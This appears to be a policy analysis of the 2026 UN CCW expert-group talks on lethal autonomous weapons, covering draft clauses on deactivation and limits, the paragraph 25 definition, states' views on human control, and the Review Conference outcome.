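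The final report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 on the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The report was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's summary quotes a clause on deactivation, so the wording states agreed may differ from the December wording.

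| Clause in the December draft | Evidence of what happened to it |
|---|---|
| Limits on duration and area | Apparently still in the draft during the last session, as something users "can" do |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the draft during the last session, and its final fate is unconfirmed |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without a person | Apparently still in the text on the last day, as paragraph 36D |
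| Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | Final wording unconfirmed |

### Whether choosing the target is enough

These clauses apply only to weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The definition still covers a weapon if people have set the target's characteristics, such as "military vehicle", but not if the people who plan or carry out the attack have determined the specific target or a specific group of targets.

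Norway gave examples of this exclusion, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks driving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the commander knows who each of them is. On the last day, the chair put on record a similar understanding that a formation the personnel have identified is a specific group, but a class of objects from which the weapon selects targets is not.

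At the start of the session, the chair had also proposed that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if people determined both its target and "the moment of engagement". Under this proposal, a weapon that spent an hour looking for one known lorry would count as autonomous, because nobody had chosen when it would strike.

Several delegations objected:

- Israel said that the essential question was who determines the target, not the precise moment at which the weapon carries out that decision. Once people have determined the target, they have already made the critical judgement.
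- China pointed out that since the First World War there have been weapons that are activated passively, so their operators cannot know the moment in advance. In its view, the addition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.
- Japan thought that the exact moment might be technically impossible to determine, and that it was unclear what "engagement" covered.

Israel's argument holds only if the commander's judgement is still valid when the weapon strikes. A commander who chose the lorry as a target at 14:00 has not decided whether to hit it at 14:55, when a family is standing beside it.

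China's example is not very convincing. The crew that lays a contact mine usually hasn't chosen a specific ship, so this exclusion would not cover the mine with or without the extra condition. A homing missile would be a better example for the objection, because its crew may choose one ship without knowing exactly when the missile will hit.

Belgium feared that adding a condition about time would exclude weapons whose users had set both the target and the timing in advance. But the December draft had no such exclusion, and the wording then under discussion already excluded weapons whose users had chosen the target, so adding a condition about time would have excluded fewer weapons.

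#### Moment, timing or circumstances

Britain proposed replacing the moment with the "circumstances" of the engagement, and the United States proposed "timing of attack". Norway, Denmark and South Africa supported the British wording, and Japan preferred the American version. Singapore objected that nobody can *determine* circumstances such as a sudden change in the weather or an enemy's reaction. It suggested that people instead "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea agreed.

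"Circumstances" seems the most useful of these words for information that goes out of date, because it can include who is standing beside the lorry. Singapore's version is more realistic, but the commander could satisfy it with a forecast made at 14:00 without checking again.

The next table compares two versions of the exclusion. It assumes a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself, so whether the definition covers the weapon depends only on the exclusion.

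| Order to the weapon | If choosing the target is enough | If people must also choose the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Strike any military vehicle in the area | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| Strike one particular lorry, whenever the weapon finds it | Outside the definition | Autonomous weapon |
| Strike one particular building at 14:55, based on a ten-year-old file | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

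The last row shows why even the stricter version would not have dealt with old information. A commander can choose the exact second of a strike and still rely on an outdated target record like the one for Minab.

The definition also seems to depend on how people use a weapon, although it is worded in terms of what the weapon can do. The same munition could count as an autonomous weapon when it searches for any tank, but not when its crew assigns it a particular one. Outsiders would find it hard to check which happened. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

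A strike can be unlawful even if the weapon falls outside the definition, because IHL applies to all weapons. But the GGE's measures, including the limits on duration and the clause on deactivation, would not apply to that weapon. Under the text, the commander's choice of the lorry at 14:00 would be enough human control, however much had changed by 14:55.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari defends drawing the line at the specific target. He argues that people can finish verifying a target before launch only if they chose it themselves. If the weapon chooses, people may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether its sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

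This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently, but a completed verification can still go out of date. The convoy is the clearest example. Norway treats it as one group because its vehicles are together at one place and time. At 40 km/h, they could be 37 km away after 55 minutes and may have split up, in which case the group the commander chose would no longer exist.

Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair read his understandings of paragraph 25 into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, they cover what the weapon can do and what a specific group is. He did not mention the moment, timing or circumstances of an attack, so his statement does not show whether any of the proposed additions were kept.

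### What states mean by control

The December draft refers to "human judgement and control". In September the chair changed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this, because the older phrase could suggest that people have to control the weapon continuously. Israel said people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it.

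Portugal insisted that control must be human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. On the British view, a timer that ends the search at 15:20 could count as control, though it cannot respond to new events.

Ireland's proposal came closest to requiring that people be able to stop a system. It would have required that they could put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not meaningfully intervene.

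Singapore is right about a single interception, but being able to intervene does not require constant control. A ship's crew can switch off its defences when an airliner approaches, even if they cannot stop each shot. Ireland's wording could have allowed for such interceptions by applying only when a person would have time to act. A system that searches for lorries for an hour would still need a way for a person to stop it.

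Positions on control and on new rules tend to go together:

| | What control requires | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Human control is important, but states should choose its forms and methods | Sees no convincing case for further restrictions |
| Türkiye | No constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use | Does not want the GGE's work to lead to them |
| United States | "Good faith human judgement and care" | Opposes them |
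| Austria | Humans must always remain in control | Wants a treaty |
| ICRC | Control over a weapon's effects in each specific attack, not necessarily over the weapon itself | Wants a treaty |

Russia's position gives states the most freedom to rely on old judgements. Under it, a state could choose a planner's approval, given weeks before the strike, as its form of control. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can have big advantages, including for compliance with international humanitarian law.

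Türkiye read out its position on the last day, before the group adopted the report, and asked for it to appear in the meeting record. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not want the report to suggest that the protocol's rules bind every state as customary law.

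Türkiye and the ICRC are closer on constant control than their language suggests. The ICRC told the GGE that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The two disagree about how much a state must do instead. The ICRC considers limits and a means of deactivation part of the minimum, while Türkiye accepts the text only as a technical reference.

The American phrase comes from the March 2026 session. Varella (2026), writing in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* for a disarmament group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that the US delegation rejected "human control" and that many delegations considered its alternative too weak. "Good faith" describes the commander's honesty, and a commander can honestly rely on a survey that is an hour out of date. "Care" might require the commander to check it, depending on how states interpret the word.

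In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) argued that a treaty should go beyond the draft by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027 and urged the group to keep all of the draft's elements.

Austria was disappointed with the final report. It told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been cut. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss the issue would not settle what the GGE had left open.

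### Two more years to develop an instrument

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. Varella counted just over 40 states in favour of moving to negotiations at the start of the March session and more than 70 by its end. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 in September. Seventy of those states were among the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority of about 55%, but the consensus rule allows a single party to block a decision.

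The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to Anews, the ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. In the committee's 2025 vote, 156 states had supported a resolution that asked the CCW to complete the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly then adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support in the committee grew by seven states between the two votes, which is a fairer comparison than setting the 2026 committee vote against the 2025 Assembly vote.

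The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a separate agreement under the CCW. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists seven countries that proposed starting negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

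Supporters of a mandate to negotiate did not get one. The conference president told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that states settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Other accounts give the word as "elaborate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

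The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years on an instrument. A group of experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limits. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The change from "negotiate" to "develop" leaves the legal form open, but the time clauses matter as much as the form. A binding protocol that kept "and/or" would still permit a weapon that nobody can call back. A political declaration could call for a new review before each strike and a working way to stop the operation, but a state that ignored it would not break the law unless a binding rule already required the same things.
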